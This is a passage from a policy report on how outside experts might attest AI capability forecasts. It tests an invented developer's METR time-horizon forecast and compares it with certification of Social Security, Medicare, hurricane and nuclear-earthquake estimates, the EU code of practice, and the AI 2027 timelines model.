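| Opus 4.6: 12 hours, February 2026 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only: 7 hours 11 minutes | March 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
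| Opus 4.6, private tasks, adjusted for errors in task length: 5 hours 20 minutes | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| Invented developer: 20 hours, October 2026 | June 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| Opus 4.6 at 80% success: about 70 minutes | November 2027 | August 2028 | December 2029 |

In every row that uses 50% success, the forecast fails at the two faster rates and holds at the slowest. So disputes about the starting value, which take up much of METR's March post, hardly affect the result. It changes only at the extremes of METR's confidence interval, and then by a narrow margin. Starting from 729 minutes, the slowest rate reaches the threshold in early December 2027, so the forecast fails. Starting from 170 minutes, the middle rate reaches it on about 2 January 2028, so the forecast holds by a day.

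Newer measurements have not settled the matter. Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person more than about 30 hours. The invented developer's starting value of 20 hours would already be too high for those tasks to measure well, and nobody could use them to confirm that a model had reached 167 hours.

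*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents new evidence on the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. For the invented forecast, this mainly affects how relevant the test tasks are. A model could have a time horizon above 167 hours on tasks that a computer can mark and still be poor at deciding what is worth working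 on.

### Half the time or four times in five

The invented forecast uses a 50% success rate, but METR also publishes horizons at 80%, which are much shorter. METR's March figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, against 12 hours at 50%. Starting from 70 minutes, a model needs about seven doublings instead of four to reach 167 hours. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the same doubling times can apply to both. As the last row of the table shows, only the fastest rate brings the 80% horizon to 167 hours before 2028.

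The success rate in the forecast is a choice of definition, so an attester cannot judge it on the evidence alone. The actuaries' criterion of fitness for purpose is more useful. An insurer that wants to know when companies will hand a month's work to a model should probably use a success rate of 80% or higher, because a worker who fails half the time needs a lot of supervision. An insurer worried about cyberattacks should use 50% or lower, because an attacker can try again. An attester could therefore accept a forecast for one of these insurers and object to the same forecast for the other.

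Many users would prefer a rate such as 99%. METR does not report one because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Whether "reasonable" excludes anything

Under ASOP No. 27, several assumptions may be reasonable for the same measurement, and different actuaries may choose different ones. In pensions, this freedom usually does limited damage. The board notes that changing an economic assumption by a quarter or half of a percentage point can move the result by several percent or more. For the invented forecast, the three published doubling times give dates 17 months apart, and one of them reverses the verdict. If all three are reasonable, a developer can pick whichever gives the conclusion it wants, and the attester's signature would give readers little assurance.

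But the tests exclude some of the range. The 196-day doubling time is an average that includes models from 2019 onwards, and METR never measured two of them, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on its newer tasks. Progress since 2023 has been clearly faster. A developer that expects a return to the older rate ought to have a reason, such as a shortage of chips, under the actuaries' guidance on changed conditions.

There is some evidence of further acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent August to October studying internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had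 no confidence in that conclusion. Its measure may also exaggerate the real improvement, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Still, a developer with similar records would find it hard to defend assuming a steady trend, let alone a slower one.

The 89-day rate has problems too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of task length. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 came from models improving across that range. GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February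 2025) had one of 60 minutes. But growth continued after that, with Opus 4.5 reaching 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days. That estimate is rough because it uses only two models, but it lies between METR's two faster rates.

An attester who weighed all this could fairly conclude that a doubling time between about 89 and 131 days is reasonable for the leading models, and that 196 days is not. Within that range, the forecast fails from every 50% starting value in the table. Requiring assumptions to be reasonable would therefore rule out the invented forecast if the developer had only industry data to rely on.

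The specimen attestation reached the opposite conclusion because the developer's own records showed a doubling every five to seven months. Those records are more relevant to that developer than an industry trend, but they cover only six models. The judgment is close, and the specimen would be better if it mentioned the industry figures.

Experts also disagree about the trend itself. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's data on real research work, at 80% success, show much slower growth from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would predict. This is a serious objection to using the chart to predict real work, but a weaker one to the invented forecast, which concerns only a test result. Even so, ASOP No. 27 requires actuaries who rely on outside experts to consider whether they know of significant disagreements among those experts. An attester who cites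 METR should therefore also mention critics like Naam.

### Signing when the range is wide

Judgement can narrow the range but not to a single number, and a second attester might give the long-run trend more weight. An attester can still sign an honest statement in a few ways.

One option is to attest a range. The developer would forecast that its horizon will reach 167 hours between, say, June and November 2027, and the attester would examine the support for both ends. Under AT 301, the accountant's report on a range adds a paragraph warning that the result may fall outside it. But a range does not support a yes-or-no forecast if the deadline falls inside it. With a range from June 2027 to May 2028, which includes the slowest rate, the developer could no longer say that no model would reach 167 hours before 2028. It would have to give a probability instead. The forecast does not have a two-thirds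 chance of failing just because two of METR's three rates make it fail.

Another is to require a sensitivity table like the one above. The attester can give a firm opinion on the table, because it is arithmetic. A draft standard from the Actuarial Standards Board, *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses in Future Cost Estimates* (2024), would similarly have actuaries who work on hurricanes and other disasters consider how much an estimate changes when they use a different historical period, and consider changing the method if the estimate changes too much. METR's three doubling times fail that check badly, since they differ mainly in the period they cover.

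A table leaves users to choose a column, and most users hired an attester because they could not make that choice themselves. The specimen's break-even figure of 4.9 months helps more, because it gives an insurer a single number to ask other experts about. An attester could also state whether that figure falls within the range they consider reasonable.

The strictest course is to sign a single figure only if the forecast holds across the whole reasonable range. This would rule out the invented forecast and probably most forecasts that look more than a year ahead, but some shorter ones could pass. Starting from the developer's 20 hours on 1 October 2026, even the 89-day rate does not reach 167 hours until late June 2027. If the developer's records showed no sign of a faster rate, an attester could therefore consider a forecast that no model will reach 167 hours before April 2027, which leaves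 almost three months to spare. The signature would cover six months instead of fifteen. That may be too short for a regulator who needs two years to write a rule, but it could be enough for an insurer who renews a policy every six months.

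## How trust-fund, hurricane and earthquake forecasts are certified

Experts in three older fields already sign statements about estimates of the finances of US Social Security and Medicare over 75 years, the cost of hurricane damage to homes in Florida, and the strength of earthquakes that might shake a nuclear power station. These estimates reach much further ahead than the invented AI forecast or concern much rarer events. In each case, several parties divide the work.

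| Task | Social Security and Medicare | Florida hurricane models | Earthquakes at nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the assumptions | Government actuaries | The company that builds the model | Outside experts, who argue for rival models |
| Who decides | The trustees of the funds | The company, but a state commission votes on whether insurers may use the model | A technical team |
| Who reviews | Technical panels of outsiders | Visiting specialists hired by the state | A peer-review panel |
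| Who signs | The chief actuary | Experts acting for the company | The peer-review panel |
| What happens on disagreement | The chief actuary can add caveats to the opinion | The majority wins, and the company can appeal | The team gives weight to every defensible view |

### Social Security's yearly opinion

Social Security's actuaries recommend assumptions about births, deaths, immigration, wages and prices, and the trustees of the funds decide which to adopt. Four politicians and officials signed the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) as trustees: the secretaries of the Treasury and of Health and Human Services, the acting secretary of Labor and the commissioner of Social Security. The law also provides for two trustees from the general public, but no public trustee signed. The trustees present the results as their own best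 estimates, which makes them the responsible party.

According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026), the law requires the trustees to report on the past year and the next five, on whether the funds can pay the benefits set by law, and on the size of any shortfall. They have done so every year since 1941. About every four years, the Social Security Advisory Board, a bipartisan federal body, also appoints a technical panel of outside actuaries, economists and demographers to review the assumptions and methods, but the trustees do not have to follow the panel's recommendations.

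Glenn's opinions for 2025 and 2026 contain no caveats. In the Social Security Administration's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion* (2020), Stephen Goss, then the chief actuary, gave the same opinion "subject to several considerations". The first was that the trustees had left out COVID-19 entirely, because they chose their assumptions before anyone could judge the pandemic's effects. Goss promised an assessment by the following year. He then listed the long-range assumptions that the trustees had changed, including lower inflation, lower interest rates and slightly fewer births, and called each one reasonable.

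Goss gave most of his section, the only part of the document that he alone signed, to a dispute about accounting. Federal budget analysts assume that after the funds run out, the government will draw on other revenue to keep paying full benefits. Goss pointed out that the law does not allow this, so the analysts were counting $16.8 trillion of spending over 75 years that the funds could not legally pay. He was correcting an impression that readers might get elsewhere, not criticising the trustees' assumptions.

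None of this is a modified opinion in the accountants' sense, since Goss never said that an assumption lacked support. Still, a pandemic that had already closed much of the economy is a large omission. Similar omissions will be common in AI forecasts, because a new model can appear after a developer fixes its assumptions but before the attester signs. Goss could reasonably settle for disclosure, because a few bad years matter less over 75 years and the next report was only a year away. In a fifteen-month AI forecast, the newest model may matter more than anything else, so an attester ought to have the developer redo the calculation before the attester signs.

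The long-range projections have not been very accurate. In 1983, after Congress overhauled the programme's finances, the trustees expected the funds to last the next 75 years, to 2057. They now expect the combined funds to run out in 2034, according to MyChesCo's *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Holds at 2034, Trustees Say*. Laws passed since 1983 explain only part of the difference.

Between the Social Security trustees' 2025 and 2026 reports, the projected 75-year deficit rose by nearly a sixth, from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable payroll (the earnings on which people pay the tax). In CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, attributes 0.16 percentage points of the increase to a tax law passed after the 2025 report and 0.21 points to lower immigration. The immigration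 effect is mainly because the trustees now assume 1.2 million temporary or unlawfully present immigrants a year in the long run, down from 1.35 million.

Glenn found both years' assumptions reasonable, and she may well have been right both times, since a reasonable assumption can change when the evidence does. But cutting one assumption by a ninth raised the 75-year deficit by about 5%, while the projected date for the combined funds to run out stayed at 2034. The same assumptions can evidently give a fairly stable forecast for the next eight years and a shaky one for the next 75, so an attester who is uneasy about a developer's long-range figures may still be able to sign its near-term ones.

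### Medicare: reasonable only under current law

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, has the same trustees but its own chief actuary, who in 2010 was Richard Foster. Just after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act that year, the trustees projected that Medicare would remain solvent 12 years longer than they had previously thought (Associated Press, 2010).

The trustees could not choose their most important assumption. They have to base their projections on the benefits and revenues in current law, even if they expect Congress to change it (American Academy of Actuaries, 2010). Foster thought two of the law's provisions could not last. One would cut doctors' fees by about 30% within three years, which he called "an implausible result". The other would reduce the yearly rise in the prices Medicare pays to hospitals, nursing homes and most other providers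 by the rate of economy-wide productivity growth. Foster argued that most providers could not raise their productivity that fast, because looking after patients takes so much labour.

The gap is small in any one year, but a price that falls behind by 1% a year ends up at less than half of what it would otherwise have been after 75 years. Foster expected Congress would have to act well before then to keep hospitals and other providers from leaving Medicare.

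Foster still had to sign an actuarial opinion, because the law requires one. In the 2010 report from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, he stated that the assumptions were reasonable for judging the funds "under current law". But he warned that the projections "do not represent a reasonable expectation for actual program operations" and referred readers to a second set based on more sustainable prices. His colleagues Shatto and Clemens (2010) had set these out in *Projected Medicare Expenditures under an Illustrative Scenario with Alternative Payment Updates*. The Associated Press described Foster's statement as, in effect, a dissenting opinion. The trustees agreed to convene an independent panel of actuaries and economists on the long-range assumptions. The following year, Foster (2011) told Congress that key elements of the law were "probably not sustainable", and said that any opinions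 he gave were his own, not the administration's.

The trustees had published what accountants call a projection, because it rested on the hypothetical assumption that Congress would not change the law. Readers could easily take it for a forecast. In the same statement, Foster approved it as a projection and refused to approve it as a forecast. An AI attester could do the same. If the invented developer relabelled its steady trend as hypothetical, the attester could sign the calculation and add, "We do not expect the trend to hold." That sentence would undo most of the harm in the relabelling, because the insurer would learn what the attester thinks of the assumption on which nearly the whole result depends.

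Foster's legal duty to give an opinion also helped his readers. Unlike an accountant, he could not quietly withdraw, and the trustees could not look for another actuary more likely to agree with them.

Foster's record shows the risk of judging attesters by results. He was right about the cuts to doctors' fees, which Congress kept postponing until it repealed the formula behind them in 2015. But he also thought it very likely that actual spending would exceed the projections, and it didn't. The 2010 report projected Medicare spending of $879 billion in 2019, and the actual figure was about $800 billion, largely because the cost of treating each patient grew much more slowly than the trustees had assumed. Someone who looked only at the total would miss that Foster's objection to the fee cuts was sound.

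### Hurricane models in Florida

Insurers in Florida use computer models to estimate how much of a home's premium should cover hurricane losses. A model generates a long series of simulated storms, estimates the wind at each house, and converts wind into damage and damage into insured losses. Private companies build most of the models and keep parts of them secret. In 1995 the state set up a panel of experts to evaluate them, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*).

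The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revises its standards every odd-numbered year. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how buildings stand up to wind), actuarial, and computing. One statistical standard covers how well a model reproduces the losses from past hurricanes. Two new standards cover the use of AI in building the models.

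A company that wants its model accepted has to submit evidence on every standard. An expert in each of the six disciplines certifies the submission, a further expert certifies the editing, and the engineer who signs must hold a Florida licence. On the Commission's form for minor updates, a senior officer of the company, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist certify that the updated model still meets the standards, that they followed their professions' standards and codes of ethics, and that nobody influenced them to bias their opinion. They sign on the company's behalf, so they are closer to a client's managers accepting responsibility for their assumptions than to an independent attester. Florida adds a requirement that people with professional reputations put their names to particular parts of the model.

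Independent reviewers hired by the state, called the Professional Team, then check the model. The team had eleven members in November 2025, all specialists in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science or computing. They visit the company, inspect its data and code, and have the model run in front of them under their control, so that nobody can recalibrate it to get a desired result. In 2025 they spent four days at the modelling firm Karen Clark & Company and five on the model of a larger firm, Verisk, according to the Commission's *KCC Professional Team Report* (2025) and *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025). A few days can be enough because the team concentrates on what has changed since the last accepted version, and Verisk has had models accepted since 1996. A first visit to an AI developer would surely take much longer.

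The team verifies information and reports what it observed, including any disagreement among its members about whether the model meets a standard. The Commission, not the team, decides whether the model is appropriate, by roll-call vote at a public meeting. It votes at least once on each group of standards, any member can ask for a separate vote on a single standard, and a majority of those present decides. The model must meet all the standards. A company whose model is rejected can appeal and bring new evidence. Insurers must use accepted methods or models, without adjusting them, to justify their hurricane rates. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* requires the state's own public model to go through the same review.

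Florida also has a workable way to handle trade secrets, one of the harder problems in AI. The team sees everything, and its members must confirm before leaving that they have deleted any secret material from their computers. The company may strike secrets from the team's report. If the two sides disagree about whether a passage is secret, it goes into a sealed envelope, which the Commission opens at a closed meeting. The state records these meetings, and the Commission may not make decisions in them. A hurricane modeller can keep evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its internal data, but the people voting on its model can still see it.

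#### What acceptance is worth

Florida law has the Commission decide whether models are "accurate or reliable" but defines neither word. The Commission takes "accurate" to mean that a model meets its standards, and "reliable" to mean that the model gives statistically similar results each time, without known bias. So when the Commission accepts a model, it makes a finding about how the company built it, much as an attestation would be a finding about the support for a forecast.

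Six models passed under the 2023 standards, and these definitions don't require them to agree. But if a company runs one model on two computer systems, the Commission requires the expected losses to match to the third decimal place and the estimates of extreme losses to be within half a percent. Two companies' models could presumably differ by far more than that for the same street, and an insurer could then choose the one it preferred. Outsiders can at least compare the models, because the Commission publishes the accepted submissions, with expected losses by ZIP code. Anyone who licensed several methods of forecasting AI would face the same problem and should publish the results side by side from the start.

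The other weakness is staffing. The Commission should have twelve members, but five seats were empty in November 2025, including those for the experts in meteorology, statistics and computer design. The state's chief financial officer fills all five seats, and the appointees' terms end with the officer's own, so the seats can all fall vacant together. The meteorology and statistics seats were already empty in June, when the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) wrote to Moody's, another modelling company. The Professional Team still had three meteorologists to do the checking, but the Commission adopted its new meteorological standards in October, four days before it published a list of members that included no meteorologist.

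The timetable would not suit AI either. The Commission adopted its latest standards in October 2025 and plans to vote on models between May and July 2027, with acceptance lasting until November 2029. If an AI developer's time horizon doubled every six months, it would grow about tenfold in the roughly 20 months before the vote. The Commission's rule that acceptance applies to one version of a model and not to its variants would carry over to AI, as would its quick procedure for small updates. On 20 June 2025, Moody's asked the Commission to accept one such update, and the Commission replied six days later.

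### Earthquakes and the range of defensible views

Florida's experts can check their models against decades of storms and insurance claims. Engineers who design nuclear power stations have much less data, because they need to know about earthquake shaking so strong that it might occur at a site only once in 10,000 years. They have to rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree. In the 1980s, two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results, both in their averages and in individual experts' views.

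The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure in 1997. The current version is the commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). The procedure is meant to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range extends to the most extreme values a well-informed expert could defend.

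The technical team first evaluates all the data, models and methods that might be relevant, including their gaps. It then combines them into a model that expresses both the best estimate and the uncertainty. Experts who favour a particular theory argue for it as "proponents", while "resource experts" supply data. The team, not these experts, decides how much weight each theory gets, and it has to document its reasons in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the analysis.

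A common tool for this is a *logic tree*, in which each branch is a defensible view with a weight. METR's three doubling times could form a simple tree. Suppose, for illustration, that a team gives 30% to a doubling time of 89 days, 50% to 131 days and 20% to 196 days. Starting from the invented developer's 20 hours, a model would reach 167 hours before 2028 at the first two rates but not at the slowest. The developer's forecast that no model will reach 167 hours by then would therefore have a 20% chance of coming true. A full study would add branches for the starting value and for whether the trend stays steady.

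A logic tree would let an attester give the 196-day rate a small weight instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. The user would then get the probability that a standard accounting opinion leaves out. Setting the weights is the hard part, and no formula produces them. SSHAC requires a named team to take responsibility for them after hearing opposing views.

#### Four levels and a closing letter

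A study can take place at one of four levels. At Level 1, a small team works mainly from existing material. At Level 2, it also consults outside experts with competing views. At Level 3, it brings them together in workshops, first on the data, then on rival models, and finally on the team's preliminary results. At Level 4, several evaluators produce their own assessments, which a facilitator combines. The aim at every level is to capture the full range of views. Involving more people and more debate makes this more likely, so the choice of level depends on how much assurance the regulator needs. After the Fukushima disaster, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every operating nuclear plant in the United States for information, and the operators re-evaluated their earthquake risk with Level 3 studies.

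A peer-review panel follows the study throughout. It checks that the team considered the relevant evidence without bias, that the resulting model captures the range of defensible views, and that the documentation is adequate. The review is complete only when the panel confirms all three points in a closing letter. This letter is the closest equivalent in the three fields to an attestation of an AI forecast, because people who did not make the estimate assess the support for it, including its uncertainty as well as its central figure.

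However, a panel that has commented on every stage of a study may find it hard to reject a result it helped to shape. Reviewing the study only at the end would keep the panel more detached, but it might then find a serious mistake too late to fix it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to limit the loss of detachment by defining everyone's role in advance. For AI forecasts, it would be sensible to add one reader who has no contact with the work until it is finished.

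The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the procedure. This is evidence that regulators find it useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right, because nobody can check a once-in-10,000-years estimate for one site against what happens there. AI forecasts are easier to check. Anyone will be able to see by January 2028 whether the invented forecast came true, if someone has built a test long enough to measure it.

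The guidance also treats every study as a snapshot. When new evidence appears, a team carries out a quick Level 1 study and compares it with the existing one. Depending on the result, the sponsor may replace the study, revise one component, adapt a regional study to a particular site, or change nothing. A developer could do something similar with each model release. A small team would update the starting value and the doubling time, and recall the full panel only if the conclusion changed.

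### Which of these conditions AI forecasting meets

Long records helped most with Social Security, where the trustees have more than 80 years of reports, and with hurricanes, where modellers have records of past storms and claims. METR's record of time horizons is much shorter, but the earthquake studies suggest that experts can sign an opinion based on sparse data, as long as it doesn't give a single confident number.

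Earthquake experts have an accepted theory to rely on where data are missing, but AI forecasters do not. Seismologists argue about how often a fault slips and how fast shaking fades with distance, but they agree that a forecast must account for the earthquake's source, the path the shaking travels and the site it reaches. Hurricane modellers agree that wind damages roofs. Social Security forecasters can at least rely on the fact that nearly everyone who will draw a pension in 2050 is already alive. No accepted theory connects a developer's supply of chips to its models' time horizons, let alone to the harm that people might do with the models. An AI logic tree would therefore need branches for theories that contradict each other about what matters, and a panel would struggle to say that it had found them all.

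AI also has no permanent body that maintains standards for forecasts. Florida's Commission updates its standards between reviews, Social Security has a permanent office of actuaries, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had two decades of studies to help it improve its guidance. METR and the other outside evaluators have relevant expertise, but they work inside companies by invitation, and none of them has the job of setting forecast standards. Governments could create such a body fairly quickly. Florida created its Commission by statute in 1995, and the Commission met its first deadline that December.

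Developers that signed the European code of practice have undertaken to forecast, but no outsider has a duty to sign an opinion on the result. Foster's case suggests that such a duty would matter most when an attester disagrees with the forecast, which is when a developer would prefer the attester to stay silent.

Experts did not have to agree before certification began in any of these fields. Florida created its Commission because actuaries disagreed, and SSHAC began with two studies that contradicted each other. Certification developed because somebody had to act on one answer. An insurer had to charge a rate, and an engineer had to decide how strong to make a reactor. Few people have to act on AI forecasts in this way yet, but an insurer that covers harm from AI would, as would a regulator that had to decide when new rules took effect.

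Medicare may be the closest parallel, despite its longer record, because the decisive assumption in its forecast was about what people would choose to do. A forecast does not affect storms or earthquakes, but Congress could read Foster's opinion and change the law, and an AI developer can read its own forecast and buy more chips, or pause. An attester can examine a developer's present plans, but a forecast of AI capabilities is partly a forecast of decisions the developer has not yet made.

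## How the assumptions behind AI forecasts are chosen and tested

Several large AI developers have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to forecast what their own models will be able to do and to write down their reasons. The code came out in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the forecasting duty. That chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

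### The European forecasting duty

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under this chapter, developers sort serious risks into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, signatories then give the dates by which they "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier that any of their current models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include "justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

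If the hypothetical developer's next tier began at a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, the developer would report a date around mid-April 2028 and list its four assumptions. An attester would need that list before starting work.

If the developer estimates that a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon, the code requires it to take measures before proceeding. The developer must also leave a safety margin that accounts for later improvements in the model and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It reassesses the whole framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if its models change materially.

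The weakness is that each developer defines its own tiers. If the invented developer defined the tier by an 80% success rate, and its models had the same tenfold gap between the two horizons as Claude Opus 4.6, its forecast date would be about 20 months later, with no change in its models or beliefs. An attester would therefore have to judge whether the tier suits the purpose before judging whether the date is reasonable.

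### A shared forecast for the industry

The code lets developers base their estimates on forecasts or surveys they produce together. In March 2026 the signatories' taskforce, which the EU's AI Office chairs, discussed collecting anonymous forecasts from across the industry once or twice a year. An attester could compare each developer's figures with the pooled forecast, and anonymity might encourage franker answers from companies that keep their release plans secret.

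Pooling the companies' forecasts anonymously would be hard. The companies would first have to agree on common milestones, because a "tier 3" at one developer may be a "tier 2" at another. With so few contributors, someone who knows the industry might guess which company gave which date. And if the companies pooled only dates, an attester could not tell whether they agreed because they had separate evidence or because they had all extended the trend on the same public chart. It would be better to collect the main assumptions too, at least the doubling time and the expected effect of AI on research.

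There is no public sign that the AI Office has decided whether to go ahead. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce's 17 July meeting covered copyright, monitoring how people use models after release, and "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses let a developer proceed because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe, and the AI Office said developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances. Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the same subjects and dates the office's own account of the meeting to 3 August.

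### Who has to check the estimates

No independent outsider has to assess the assumptions behind a developer's forecasts. The AI Office receives each developer's unredacted framework within five business days of its approval, and since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to demand documents. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The safety requests among them concerned security, outside testing of models and monitoring after release. The office could presumably ask about timelines in the same way, and a developer that gave an estimate of 2028 while planning internally for 2027 would risk a fine for misleading information. But the office has no duty to give an opinion on any estimate.

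In the code, Samwald and colleagues have developers provide their boards with internal assurance and, "as appropriate", external assurance about how they assess and reduce risk. This assurance covers whether the processes are adequate, so a developer could meet the requirement with a careful procedure that produced an implausible date. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered companies a checklist for this part of the code, which covers how responsibilities are divided within the company.

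The AI Office is also working on a system for scoring outside evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test models, and be free of the developer's financial and managerial influence. Most of these requirements would suit someone attesting to forecasts, but the required skills are for testing existing models.

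The public may never see the estimates. METR (2025) has published a template framework for companies with a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers, but the code requires developers to publish at most a summary. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it, which could easily include the expected date of a much more capable model. Volunteers, who have done some of the most thorough reviews of AI forecasts so far, would then have nothing to check.

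### A published model and its critic

The best-known example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025 with its code. The model estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding in AI research as well as a leading company's best engineer, only much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends the trend in time horizons. The other estimates when models will reach the top of a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, then adds time for the differences between those tasks and real work. Both methods use many simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, to produce a distribution of dates.

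In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Much of it concerned the first method's "superexponential" option, under which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast had given this option substantial probability.

Over longer periods, the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time dominates the forecast. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take 10*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months, which never exceeds 10*T*. With a first doubling of six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, wherever it starts. A model that could manage only one-second tasks today would reach 167 hours in about 52 months, against 115 months with a constant six-month doubling time. Titotal found the same behaviour in the published model, where even unrealistically short starting horizons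 led to superhuman coders within a few years, so the measurements of present models hardly affected the results of those runs.

Titotal also objected that the accelerating curve fitted past measurements poorly when extended backwards, and that the model's treatment of AI help with research didn't match history. Other complaints were about presentation. In places the code did not do what the text described, and a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model's curves.

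Eli Lifland, a co-author, published a reply in which he accepted some of the criticisms and defended the general approach, including the acceleration. There are two main arguments for the acceleration. An AI that can do anything a person can do has, in effect, no limit on the length of its tasks, and doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity. It may also take fewer new skills to go from one month to two than from one day to two. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither supports 10% in particular or implies that the acceleration has already begun. The faster growth that METR has measured since 2024 is some evidence that it has, though the choice of test tasks may explain part of that growth.

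In December 2025 the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was several years later than the old model's, mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group kept the assumption that titotal had criticized most strongly, that successive doublings can become easier.

### What an attester would have had to raise

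Some of titotal's objections required little judgement. Where the code and the text disagree, an attester cannot say that the authors calculated the forecast correctly from their stated assumptions, and would have to ask them to correct one or the other before signing. Similarly, an attester who had signed an opinion on the model should not let the graph, which doesn't come from the model, appear beside that opinion.

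The assumed acceleration is harder to assess. The authors disclosed it and gave reasons, so an attester could not treat it as a hidden assumption. But because it affects the result so strongly, the attester would have to test it against past data, rerun the model without it, and report how far the dates moved. A reader who learned that the starting value barely affected some of the runs would probably trust the model's precision less, whatever they thought of its conclusion.

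The acceleration also matters more the further ahead a forecast extends. In the invented forecast, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last moves the date for reaching 167 hours from mid-April 2028 to mid-February 2028. The forecast still holds, and fails only if each doubling is about 19% shorter than the last. An attester could therefore sign a forecast for the next year or so without settling the dispute between Lifland and titotal, but could not do so for a forecast covering the next five years.

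More broadly, Titotal doubts that anyone should base decisions on models like this. An attester who shared that doubt would have a reason to turn down the job, but could not raise it as an objection in a report about one forecast.

This informal review was free to read and more detailed than many journals' reviews would have been. But it appeared about two months after *AI 2027* had reached its audience, and it happened because one capable person chose to do it. Nobody had agreed beforehand what titotal would examine or what the authors had to answer. An insurer reading the critique and the reply would still have had to decide alone whether the model's assumptions were reasonable.

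### The wording of the question

When forecasters have no trend to extend, they often use surveys, and the wording of a question can change the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116.

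An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is therefore hard to explain by different beliefs about technology. Perhaps people who think about "occupations" picture a particular surgeon or teacher and find it harder to imagine a machine replacing that person.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. Researchers asked for the chance of an event by a fixed year tended to imply later dates than those asked for the year by which the chance would reach a fixed level. The survey's questions about catastrophe had a similar problem. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, the median answer was 5%. A different group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically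 by humans failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

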